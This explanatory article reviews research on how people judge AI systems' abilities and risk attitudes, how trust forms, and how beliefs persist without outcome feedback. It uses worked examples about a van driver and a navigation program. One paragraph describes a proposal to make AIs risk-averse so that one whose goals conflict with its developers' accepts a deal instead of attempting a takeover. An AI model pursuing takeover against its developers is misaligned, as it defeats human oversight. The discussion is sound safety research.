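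The 911 people who estimated ChatGPT's chances of answering correctly expected it to do worse on harder questions, giving it about 90 per cent on the easiest and 65 per cent on the hardest. Their estimates for a randomly chosen person fell more steeply, from 85 to 30 per cent. They expected ChatGPT to do better on easy questions, and worse on hard ones, than it actually did. The same estimates would be too low at every level of difficulty for a newer model that answered nearly everything correctly, and furthest off for the hardest questions.

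Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked again about a different, hard question. A success raised estimates more the harder the question was for people, by an extra 1.6 percentage points for every ten points of difficulty. A failure lowered estimates more the easier the question was, by about 0.8 points for every ten.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

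### An easy failure and a hard success

Suppose the van driver tries out an AI assistant. It makes a mistake in adding up three parcel weights, a task that is easy for people, and then finds the shortest route through 12 stops, which is hard for people. The driver assumes that the assistant is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that either kind would do better on tasks that people find easy.

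The easy failure would happen 2 per cent of the time with a strong assistant and 30 per cent with a weak one, so the chance that this one is strong drops from 50 to 6 per cent (0.02 / 0.32). A strong assistant would pass the hard task 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent. After both results, the chance that it is strong is

(0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.014 / 0.044 = 32 per cent

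| Chance of success | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant, as the driver imagines it | 70% | 10% |
| Strong assistant, as the driver imagines it | 98% | 70% |
| Forecast before any results | 84% | 40% |
| Forecast after the easy failure | 72% | 14% |
| Forecast after the hard success as well | 79% | 29% |
| Forecast after ten tasks of each kind | 98% | 70% |
| The assistant's real pattern | 60% | 90% |

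Suppose the driver can do 95 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones unaided. The best plan is to do the easy tasks by hand and give the hard ones to the assistant. After the first two results, the driver expects the assistant to be worse at both and stops using it. If the driver instead keeps using it until it has tried ten tasks of each kind and got six easy ones and nine hard ones right, the driver becomes almost certain that it is strong and hands over everything. The driver's model does not allow for an assistant that is better at hard tasks than easy ones, so more evidence only replaces the mistake of not using the assistant with the mistake of using it for everything.

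A driver who kept a separate record for each kind of task, with a uniform prior, would estimate 33 and 67 per cent after the first two results, and 58 and 83 per cent after all 20. But a driver who kept separate records for 50 kinds of task would know almost nothing about any of them for months. Generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones is sensible when the same ability underlies both, as it largely does for people taking a mathematics test. It is also a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a system. It becomes harmful when the system's abilities are uneven and the person doesn't revise the assumption.

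### The cost of a wrong assumption

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that people who judge how hard a task is for an AI entirely by how hard it is for humans end up using the AI for both of two kinds of task or for neither. In their experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a person and an AI, saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose which of the two would answer ten easy and ten hard questions. People were right on 78 per cent of the easy questions and 23 per cent of the hard ones, and the AI was right on 66 per cent of both.

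Using people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using only people. Overusing the AI would therefore lose far fewer correct answers here than not using it at all.

Fewer participants used the AI for everything when the researchers presented it as a "black box" (15 per cent) than when it had a name and a human-like presentation (34 per cent), and more made the best choice (73 per cent compared with 55 per cent). In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants also overused the AI less with the black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Many people in that sample had misjudged which questions people found hard, so the researchers labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

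People also judge the kind of mistake an AI makes by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but only some misread the question in a way a person might. For example, a person asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, but would be unlikely to give advice on baby food.

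After the less humanlike mistakes, 39 per cent of parents chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent after the more humanlike ones. Only about six people (1.3 per cent) and 15 people (3.3 per cent), respectively, went on to use Dewey, so the effect on actual use is uncertain. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those put off by a strange mistake probably missed good advice.

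### A test from 2026

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect by measuring how much people would pay to use an AI. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success, and did not see the results until the end.

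Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid half a cent for each percentage point of expected success, so these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent. The tool had succeeded 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. Participants may have bid cautiously. They may also have doubted their own skill as well as the tool, because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

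Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones (23 against 25 cents). The study's design may explain this apparent conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so people who saw the tool fail at easy ones also saw it succeed at hard ones, and the two surprises can cancel out. They cancel exactly in the driver's case, where the forecasts would have been the same 79 and 29 per cent if the assistant had passed the easy task and failed the hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this by showing each person a single result.

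Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing. If it holds, people who become familiar with AI may rely less on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, and the results from 2023 may overstate how much current users rely on it. The experiment did not test whether familiarity also teaches people where current models fail, because the researchers staged the failures and gave them a simple pattern.

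## How people judge an agent's attitude to risk

When a system fails, it may be bad at its task, or it may have accepted a risk that a more cautious system would have avoided. For example, a navigation program that sends a van up a closed mountain pass may have forecast the weather badly, or it may have correctly estimated a 70 per cent chance that the pass was open and recommended it because that route saves time on average. A driver who suspects bad forecasting should look for better forecasts, but one who suspects that the program accepts too much risk can keep using its forecasts and ignore its recommendations.

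### Why results are not enough

Suppose the program is equally likely to be one of three types. A skilled and cautious program fails 10 per cent of the time. A skilled and bold one fails 40 per cent of the time because it takes more gambles. An unskilled and cautious one also fails 40 per cent of the time, because it misjudges which roads are safe. If the driver sees one failure, the chance that the program is skilled and bold becomes

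(1/3 × 0.4) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 4/9

The chance that it is unskilled and cautious is also 4/9, and the chance that it is skilled and cautious drops to 1/9. After ten failures in 25 trips, the driver can be almost certain that the program is not both skilled and cautious. But boldness and lack of skill remain equally likely explanations however many trips the driver sees, because both predict the same failure rate.

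The driver can tell the two explanations apart by looking at which options the program declines. Suppose a bold program passes up a clearly safer road on 70 per cent of mornings, and a cautious program does so on 10 per cent. The driver sees the program pass up a safer road once, on a different morning from the failure.

| Type of program | Before any evidence | After one failure | After also seeing it pass up a safer road |
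|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and cautious | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| Skilled and bold | 33% | 44% | 85% |
| Unskilled and cautious | 33% | 44% | 12% |

The driver doesn't need to know how that second morning's trip turned out. Withholding outcomes therefore removes the direct evidence about a system's skill but leaves most of the evidence about its risk attitude, as long as people can see its choices and the alternatives.

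When a trading algorithm loses a fifth of an investor's money in a month, it may have forecast prices badly, or forecast them well but staked too much on each forecast. An investor who looks only at the loss might replace a good forecaster with a bad one that stakes less. Knowing the size of the algorithm's stakes would help the investor distinguish bad forecasting from excessive risk.

Boldness is also different from a tendency to make severe errors. A program that is wrong on 2 per cent of days and delays the driver by five hours each time causes an average delay of six minutes a day. One that is wrong on 10 per cent of days and delays the driver by 40 minutes each time causes an average delay of only four minutes. Someone who expects an AI's rare mistakes to be disastrous may sensibly refuse to use it, even if they think that it is accurate and that it would never knowingly gamble.

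### What choices reveal

Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, describe risk attitude with a formula for how much an option is worth to an agent:

*U* = *p* × *r*ᵅ

Here *p* is the probability of the reward, *r* is its size and *α* is the agent's risk attitude. An agent with an *α* of 1 is risk-neutral and considers only the average reward. An agent with a lower *α* is cautious (risk-averse), and one with a higher *α* is bold (risk-seeking).

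Suppose an agent can choose between 20 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of 50. In a later choice, the chance falls to 30 per cent. The table uses the *α* values of a cautious and a bold agent from Pan and colleagues' experiment, with a risk-neutral agent between them.

| Agent | Value of 20 for sure | Value of a 50% chance of 50 | Value of a 30% chance of 50 | Gambles if the chance of 50 exceeds |
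|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (*α* = 0.68) | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 54% |
| Risk-neutral (*α* = 1) | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| Bold (*α* = 1.87) | 271 | 752 | 451 | 18% |

Values are comparable only within a row. When the chance is 50 per cent, the cautious agent takes the sure 20 and the other two gamble, so observers cannot tell from this choice whether an agent that gambles is risk-neutral or bold. When the chance is 30 per cent, only the bold agent gambles. An agent that gambles at 50 per cent but not at 30 must have an *α* between about 0.76 and 1.31.

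This reasoning assumes that the agent always picks the option it values more. People are less consistent, so Pan and colleagues let the chance of gambling rise gradually with the difference in value:

chance of gambling = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*γ* × (*U* of gamble − *U* of sure option)))

A higher *γ* makes the agent's choices more consistent. If *γ* is 1, the cautious agent in the table still takes the 50 per cent gamble about 37 per cent of the time, because it values the two options almost equally. One such gamble is weak evidence of boldness, so an observer would need to see several.

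The observer must also know what odds the agent was facing. Some agents treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Researchers call this ambiguity attitude, and Pan and colleagues represent it with a second number, *β*:

*U* = (*p* + *β* × *A*/2) × *r*ᵅ

*A* is the share of the odds that is hidden. In the experiment, a pie chart showed the odds of each gamble, and a grey mask sometimes covered part of it. One simulated agent avoided hidden odds (*α* = 1.1, *β* = −0.83) and another sought them out (*α* = 0.9, *β* = 0.83). With no mask, both would take a 50 per cent chance of 50 over a sure 20. If a mask covers half the chart, the first agent acts as if its chance were 29 per cent and takes the sure 20, while the second acts as if its chance were 71 per cent and gambles. An observer who had seen only the masked gamble might call the first agent cautious and the second bold, although the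 first is slightly bolder when the odds are known.

### Expectations before seeing any choices

People form expectations about how bold others are before they watch them choose. Liu, Ullman and McCoy (2019), in *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, asked 172 people online to compare a sure $100 with 40 hypothetical lotteries, and to predict how the average other player would rate the same options. Participants preferred the sure $100 to an even chance of $200, but expected other people to find the two equally attractive. Judging by their ratings across all 40 lotteries, 47 per cent of participants thought others were bolder than themselves, 14 per cent thought others were more cautious, and 39 per cent saw no clear difference.

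Participants also estimated what prize would make an even-chance lottery as attractive as $100. Their answers averaged $267 for themselves and $210 for others, which correspond to an *α* of about 0.71 and 0.93. The median was $200 in both cases, so the averages partly reflect some participants who named large sums for themselves. Still, people who judged others to be bolder in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the answers reflected real beliefs rather than carelessness.

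People who extended this belief to machines would expect an unfamiliar AI to take more risks than they would themselves, but Liu and colleagues asked only about people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) examined how people predict an AI's choices. Participants first made their own choices in nine problems involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and predicted its average choice in each. Each prediction within 10 per cent of the true average earned ten US cents.

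The paper concludes that people misperceive how well an AI's choices align with human ones. Its design comes close to directly testing what people believe about a machine's risk attitude, because the problems are the same for everyone and participants are paid for accurate predictions. But participants received no feedback during the experiment, so it measures the expectations they brought with them, not how they would change those expectations after watching the chatbot choose.

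### Learning from another agent's choices

Experiments on how people learn an agent's attitude to risk from its choices have mostly concerned human peers. In *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers did three kinds of trial. They chose between a sure $10 and a gamble with a higher possible payoff, watched a peer make such choices, and predicted the peer's choices, with a cash prize for a correct prediction. According to Caltech, the researchers' university, the "peer" was a computer algorithm. Volunteers never saw whether a gamble paid off.

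They nevertheless learned to predict the peer's choices, and learned faster when the peer's risk attitude resembled their own. One explanation is that people start by assuming others are like themselves, so they have less to learn when the assumption is right. Brain scans also linked this learning to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain.

Pan and colleagues used the same three kinds of trial with 40 people. Each participant made choices alone, then watched one agent and predicted its choices. They later chose alone again before watching a second agent with the opposite risk attitude. The cautious agent took about 25 per cent of the gambles and the bold one about 75 per cent. Participants saw no outcomes, and they could not learn from the prediction trials because the agent's choice was hidden. Their predictions still improved over time for both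 agents.

The predictions may not have required much understanding, however. Pan and colleagues used test choices in which the gamble and the sure option had the same average reward, so an observer could do well by remembering that one agent usually gambles and the other usually doesn't. A harder test of whether the observer had learned each agent's risk attitude would be to predict the odds at which it switches from the sure option to the gamble, as in the table above. The researchers also excluded participants who did no better than chance at predicting an agent, so the results show how people who can do the task learn, but give little indication of how many people can do it.

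In another experiment by Pan and colleagues, 56 people first watched an agent choose only among gambles whose odds were visible. They could then predict its choices for that kind of gamble, but not for gambles with partly hidden odds. After they had watched it choose among some of those too, their accuracy came close to 100 per cent. So people didn't assume that an agent willing to gamble on known odds would also gamble on unknown ones. For the van driver, the equivalent would be learning how a program behaves when it has a good forecast and finding that this doesn't help predict what it recommends when half its weather stations are down.

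Pan and colleagues' participants thought they were watching people. The experimenters showed the simulated agents with photographs of two men taken from behind. They photographed each participant in the same way and explained that future participants might see that person's choices. In a later replication, the agents' choices came from two real participants, and the researchers excluded anyone who said they doubted the set-up. The study is good evidence that people can learn a person's risk attitude without seeing outcomes. They may learn a machine's risk attitude in the same way, but they may also be more likely to attribute a machine's gambles to its programming or a fault than they would a person's.

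Few studies directly test what people believe about a machine's attitude to risk, and even fewer test how people revise those beliefs. A suitable experiment could combine elements of the studies above. Participants would see a machine's forecasts, its options and its choices. Some would watch a cautious machine and others a bold one with equally accurate forecasts. They would then predict the machine's choices at different odds and separately estimate how accurate its forecasts were. If people mistake boldness for lack of skill, those who watched the bold machine would rate its forecasts as less accurate.

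### Becoming more like the agent

Watching an agent's choices can also change the observer's own. In a study by Suzuki and colleagues, volunteers gambled more after watching a peer who took risks. Brain scans suggested that this came from a change in how the caudate nucleus represented risk, not in how the brain represented average reward.

Pan and colleagues found that participants moved towards both the cautious and the bold agent, but that the cautious agent had more influence after adjusting for how far each participant started from the agent. Participants who started one unit of *α* further from the cautious agent moved about 0.45 units further towards it. For the bold agent, the figure was 0.07, which was not clearly different from zero. In the replication, with 61 people, the figures were 0.43 for the cautious agent and 0.12 for the bold one.

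Measurement error could explain part of this pattern. Someone who happened to gamble unusually often in the session before they saw the cautious agent would seem to start far from it and then move towards it, even if they were only returning to their usual behaviour. But such chance variation would also affect the comparison with the bold agent, so it doesn't readily explain why the cautious agent had more influence. For attitudes to hidden odds, Pan and colleagues found no reliable difference in influence between the two agents.

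An algorithm's advice seems to have a similar effect. Narayanan, Somasundaram and Seifert (2025), in *Risk-averse algorithmic support and inventory management*, gave people a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will buy. Recommendations from a highly risk-averse algorithm strongly influenced people's orders, even after the recommendations stopped. The influence was about as strong when the advice came from a human, and when people had chosen the algorithm themselves instead of being assigned it. People relied more on advice that contrasted with their own risk attitude.

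These changes make beliefs harder to measure. A driver who begins to accept more of a bold program's recommendations may have decided that the program forecasts well, or may have become more willing to gamble on the pass. Pan and colleagues found that the size of the shift in participants' own risk attitude was not significantly related to how well they predicted the agent, which suggests that the two can change separately. Persistent behavior is ambiguous for the same reason. The people in Narayanan and colleagues' experiments kept ordering cautiously after the algorithm's advice ended, but they may have done so because they remembered the algorithm as cautious or because they kept using its last figures as a starting point.

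### Trust in bold and cautious robots

In *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment* (2020), Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues tested whether a robot's risk attitude affects trust in it. Forty people supervised a robot in a virtual nuclear site as it made decisions involving risk. They could question each decision, question it further, and then accept or change it. Their pay depended on performance, so that a bad decision would cost them money.

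The robot was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, or it imitated a human approach to risk. Participants trusted the risk-seeking robot significantly less than each of the others. Trust in the other three did not differ significantly, although Bridgwater and colleagues had expected the human approach to increase trust. With 40 participants, the experiment could have missed small differences, but its results suggest that people object to risk-seeking more than they value a close match to human behaviour.

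Participants may have trusted the risk-seeking robot less without recognising its risk attitude. Someone who saw it choose a dangerous option could have concluded that it was willing to take the risk, or that it had not noticed the danger. The difference matters because engineers could fix excessive risk-taking by changing how the robot weighs losses, while a failure to notice danger might require better sensors.

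A robot can also lose its human partner's trust by misjudging that partner's attitude to risk. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired robots with risk-averse or risk-seeking partners. Some robots had the right model of their partner's risk attitude and others had the opposite one. When the robot had the wrong model, teams with a risk-averse human took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking human took fewer. In simulations, the robot's actions also surprised the human partner more. The paper argues that these effects would damage trust, but a simulated partner's surprise is only indirect evidence of what a real person would feel.

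*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) models trust explicitly. In its simulation, a person searches a series of sites that may contain a threat, and a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it avoids injury but takes time. The person and the recommending robot may weigh injury against delay differently, so one may be more willing to take risks than the other.

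A mismatch between the simulated person's and the robot's attitudes to risk hardly mattered when threats were rare. When threats were common, trust could fall very low if one was risk-averse and the other risk-taking. But trust was also generally low in one case where both were extremely cautious. The robot chose what was best on average, while the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, which is a form of outcome bias.

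Suppose that, in a simplified version of the task, an injury and the delay from sending the armoured robot each count as a loss of ten points, and the person gives injury a weight of 0.8 and delay a weight of 0.2. Sending the armoured robot then always means a weighted loss of two points. Going in without it means a loss of eight if there is a threat and none otherwise. If 30 per cent of sites contain a threat, the average loss from going in without it is 2.4 points, so a robot that uses the person's weights should recommend sending the armoured robot every time.

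However, 70 per cent of sites are empty, and at each one the person sees that protection wasted time. In Bhat and colleagues' model, recommending protection at an empty site counts as a failure. If successes and failures have equal weight, trust in the cautious robot settles at 0.30. Trust in a reckless robot that always advises going in unprotected settles at 0.70, even though its advice is worse by the person's own standards. If 70 per cent of sites contain a threat, the two figures swap. Seeing every outcome can therefore teach people to prefer a risk attitude they would reject if they considered the odds, at least when the bad outcome is uncommon.

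Bhat and colleagues also simulated a robot that inferred a person's priorities from which recommendations they accepted and rejected. The robot maintained trust across the full range of priorities. They then ran an experiment with real people in a setting where threats were common. When the robot did not start with a good estimate of a person's priorities, adapting to that person improved their trust and their opinion of the robot's performance.

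### Robots that urge people to take risks

Some experiments on robots and risk measure how a robot influences the user's own risk-taking, rather than how the user judges the robot's attitude to risk. Most use the balloon analogue risk task, in which a person inflates 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump adds a penny to a temporary bank, and the person can collect the money at any time. If the balloon bursts first, that balloon earns nothing.

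In *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2020), 180 psychology students did this task alone, beside a silent humanoid robot, or beside one that encouraged them to keep pumping. The encouraging robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a participant stopped before 50 pumps, and also spoke after a balloon burst. Compared with working alone, the median number of pumps was 23% higher and the median number of bursts 38% higher with the encouraging robot, while the silent robot made little difference.

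The encouraged participants also earned about 20 per cent more on average than those who worked alone. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so a person who planned to stop after *n* pumps would earn an average of *n* × (1 − *n*/128) pence per balloon. That is 27.5 pence for 40 pumps and 32 pence for 64, the most profitable number. The encouragement to continue beyond 40 pumps was therefore good advice for anyone who wanted to maximise their average earnings.

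Encouragement may also have weakened people's response to bad results. Participants who worked alone typically pumped about 19 per cent less after a balloon burst than on the balloon before it. Encouraged participants did not cut back, but those beside the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either, so it is unclear how much the encouragement contributed.

Later work gives stronger evidence that a robot can make people more cautious. In *Robots to the Rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) compared three groups, 172 students in all, who worked alone, with an encouraging robot or with a discouraging one. The discouraging robot made remarks such as "I think you are risking too much." Students who worked with it pumped about 37 per cent less than those who worked alone, and earned less as a result. Discouragement had more effect on people who had a better impression of the robot.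 Encouragement had no significant effect. Gummerum and colleagues describe a similar 2023 result by Di Dio and co-authors, who used virtual human and robot characters.

The students who worked alone in the 2025 experiment rated themselves as more willing to take risks than the other two groups (4.07 compared with 3.52 on a scale from 0 to 7). This difference may have hidden an effect of encouragement. It can't explain why the discouraged group took fewer risks than the encouraged one, since those two groups rated themselves equally. Students in the 2025 experiment also earned tickets for a prize draw instead of cash, which was the reward in the earlier study.

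None of this shows what participants believed about the robot's own attitude to risk. The robot never chose between a sure reward and a gamble, and someone who encourages others to take risks might not take those risks themselves. It is also uncertain whether people's risk-taking is related to their trust in robots. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), another study of robots that encourage risk-taking, calls this question "as yet unexplored".

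### What risk attitude an AI agent should have

An AI agent's attitude to risk has practical consequences when the agent acts for its user, for example by booking flights or investing money. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers, considers two models of the relationship between agent and user. A proxy agent represents its user and so should copy the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits.

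A user of a proxy agent can predict its decisions by asking what they would do themselves. With an off-the-shelf tool, the same method will mislead anyone who is bolder or more cautious than its risk setting. For example, a cautious saver who assumes that an investment tool is set to be as cautious as they are may not check its choices until it has lost money.

Copying the user's risk attitude also has drawbacks. Rethink Priorities points out that a reckless agent could expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. It could also harm people who never agreed to the risk. A developer might therefore have the agent follow the user's risk attitude only within limits, which the user would need to know.

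Developers may also want an AI to be cautious for reasons unrelated to its users. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that an AI whose goals conflict with its developers' would accept a deal instead of attempting a takeover. A risk-neutral AI with a 50 per cent chance of gaining everything would refuse any offer of less than half. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, an AI with an *α* of 0.5 would accept anything over a quarter, because a sure quarter has a value of √0.25 = 0.5, the same as a 50 per cent chance of everything.

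All of these proposals assume that an AI has a stable risk attitude that developers can set. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested this by giving six small open language models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. All six scored in the average range when the instructions were neutral. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with neutral instructions, 16 with cautious ones (the lowest of the survey's five categories) and 45 with aggressive ones (the highest).

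The models differed more when they chose between lotteries. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility formula to each model's choices. The best formula predicted 94 per cent of one model's choices but only 60 per cent of another's. If no formula fits a model's choices well, an observer could watch many decisions without finding a risk attitude. Further training on examples of the desired choices changed the models' behaviour more reliably than instructions did.

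These models are far smaller than the ones most people use, so their scores may not apply to current assistants. The effect of instructions is still a reason for caution. If a company changes an assistant's instructions without telling its users, their beliefs about how it behaves will be out of date.

### Telling an AI how much risk to take

Users of a proxy agent have to convey their risk attitude to the agent, either by describing it or by letting the agent see their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and had each copy predict what the participant would choose in 13 new problems.

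The copy that had seen the participant's choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy with written instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap is small, and some problems had an obviously better option that the AI would have picked given almost any description. But another model, GPT-5.4, gave similar results, and choices worked better than instructions for about half the participants and worse for a quarter.

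The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task worked about as well as the choices. The advantage of choices was also greatest for participants who often broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory behind formulas like Pan and colleagues'. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to a gamble but switch when the chances of both prizes shrink by the same proportion. Such a person may have trouble describing a rule that fits both choices, though an AI can learn the pattern from examples.

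Before they saw any results, participants also decided which copy of the AI should choose for them. Most picked the one they thought would predict their choices better, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. The share who picked the better copy was not significantly higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People can therefore give an AI useful evidence of their risk attitude without being able to judge how well it has learned that attitude.

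## Experiments that withhold outcomes

Suppose a researcher measures how reliable the van driver thinks the navigation program is by asking for 40 predictions about its forecasts. If the driver sees the result after each prediction, the last prediction draws on 39 more results than the first, so the belief changes during the measurement. Many experiments avoid this by splitting the session into two phases. Participants first learn about a system with the results shown, then make decisions or predictions with the results hidden. The researcher treats these later answers as repeated measurements of the belief participants held when the results stopped.

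The method works only if participants' beliefs about the automation stay the same once outcomes are withheld. Whether beliefs persist without feedback also matters outside the laboratory. For example, a dispatcher may learn about a program from drivers who report back every evening, then move to an office where no one reports back.

### The two-phase design

Psychologists who study learning from reward often use this design. *What would my avatar do?* describes one example, the probabilistic selection task. People choose between two Japanese characters at a time and learn after each choice whether it was correct. In one pair, character A is correct 80 per cent of the time and character B 20 per cent. In the other two pairs, the better characters are correct 70 and 60 per cent of the time. After three blocks of 60 choices, people complete a final block without feedback, in which they see every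 possible pairing of the six characters four times.

Most of the pairings in the final block are new, and people don't see the results of their choices. Someone who picks A over a character they have never seen beside it must therefore be using what they learned earlier. The researchers also count how often people avoid B, since a person can learn that A is good without learning equally well that B is bad.

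Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to beliefs about risk attitude. Their prediction trials hid the agent's real choice "to prevent further learning from the feedback". Participants earned ten yuan if one randomly selected prediction was correct, which gave them a reason to use what they knew. In the replication, participants were asked after each block whether they had been choosing for themselves, observing or predicting, and they answered correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

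The information researchers need to hide depends on which belief they are studying. Hiding only the payoffs would not have stopped participants from learning the agent's risk attitude, because they could still see its choices. The prediction blocks were short and observation soon resumed, so the experiment provides little information about how long such a belief lasts without new evidence.

### Why a belief might stay put

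The argument for preservation is that people revise their beliefs about a system by prediction error, the difference between the result they expected and the one they saw. When results are hidden, there is no such difference to learn from, so their beliefs should stay the same until results return.

In the delta rule and the beta-binomial model, people by definition can't learn how reliable automation is without seeing outcomes, because Strickland et al. (2024) treat each learning experience as an observation of whether an automated decision was correct. Participants in that study always saw the correct answer, so the models' success with those data is not evidence about what people do when they don't see it.

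For the conclusion to follow, the first premise must be that people revise their beliefs *only* in response to prediction errors about outcomes. This would be false if people find other evidence of a system's accuracy, or if their beliefs change with time alone. The second premise is false if people treat a missing result as a result.

### Agreement as a substitute for results

A driver who isn't told whether a forecast was right can still notice whether it matched their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use this as evidence. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's, and then gave a final answer. They received no results at any point in the experiment.

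The first phase used 20 cases on which people in a pilot study were confident and mostly gave the same answer. The majority answer was correct in 14 of these cases. Lu and Yin built three models that were each correct in 14 cases too, but agreed with the majority answer in 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the 20 cases. In the second phase, the three models gave identical advice on ten cases that people found hard to judge.

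People whose model had agreed with them more in the first phase relied on it more in the second. From the lowest to the highest level of agreement, the rate at which final answers matched the model's rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and the rate at which people switched to its answer rose by about half a standard deviation. Reliance increased both where the model was right and where it was wrong. People whose model had agreed with them more also thought it was more accurate.

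A little algebra shows how strong the illusion could be. If a person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

*g* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

A person who knows *g* and has an opinion about *h* can solve for the model's accuracy:

*m* = (*g* + *h* − 1) / (2*h* − 1)

In the experiment, people's first answers matched those of the three models 45, 67 and 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thought they were right in 95 per cent of these cases would conclude that the models were right about 44, 69 and 95 per cent of the time. Each model was actually right 70 per cent of the time.

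The inference went wrong because people were overconfident and because the model that agreed with them most was wrong in exactly the cases where most people were. Agreement is useful evidence when judgements are independent and *h* is realistic. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) found that when advisers' judgements were independent of participants' own, people could detect subtle differences between advisers, such as how well an adviser's confidence matched its accuracy, with or without objective feedback. They propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for the missing feedback.

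Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that, without outcome feedback, people judge a model by more than how often it agrees with them. When people agreed with the model mainly on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance. When they agreed mainly on cases they were unsure about, such disagreements made no clear difference. Lu and Yin excluded about a quarter of the participants to make levels of agreement comparable across the groups, so this pattern is less secure than the main effect.

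In their first experiment, people's beliefs changed during 20 cases in which they saw no results, which contradicts the first premise. But the impression they had formed by then carried over into the next ten cases, also without results, which is some evidence that beliefs persist for a short time.

### Evidence in the task itself

People can also learn without feedback when the task contains evidence of its own. In *Flexible structure learning under uncertainty*, people learned the patterns in sequences of symbols. Seventeen of the 18 who received feedback on every trial improved, as did 12 of the 15 who received none, presumably because the sequences themselves revealed the patterns. Of the 18 who received random feedback, 10 improved. The groups are too small to establish that random feedback is worse than none, but it didn't appear to help.

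Advice can also contain evidence of its own quality. If a program recommends a pass that the driver can see is under snow, the driver can tell that the advice is bad without learning the outcome. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 to explain why people in an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) could judge advisers without feedback.

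Jones and colleagues tested whether conversations with a language model provide enough evidence of this kind. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In one experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against that answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned which students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They also gave about half the students a one-line hint instead of the conversation.

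| Accepted the assistant's wrong answer on the fifth question | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, results shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, results hidden | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, results shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, results hidden | 19% | 16% |

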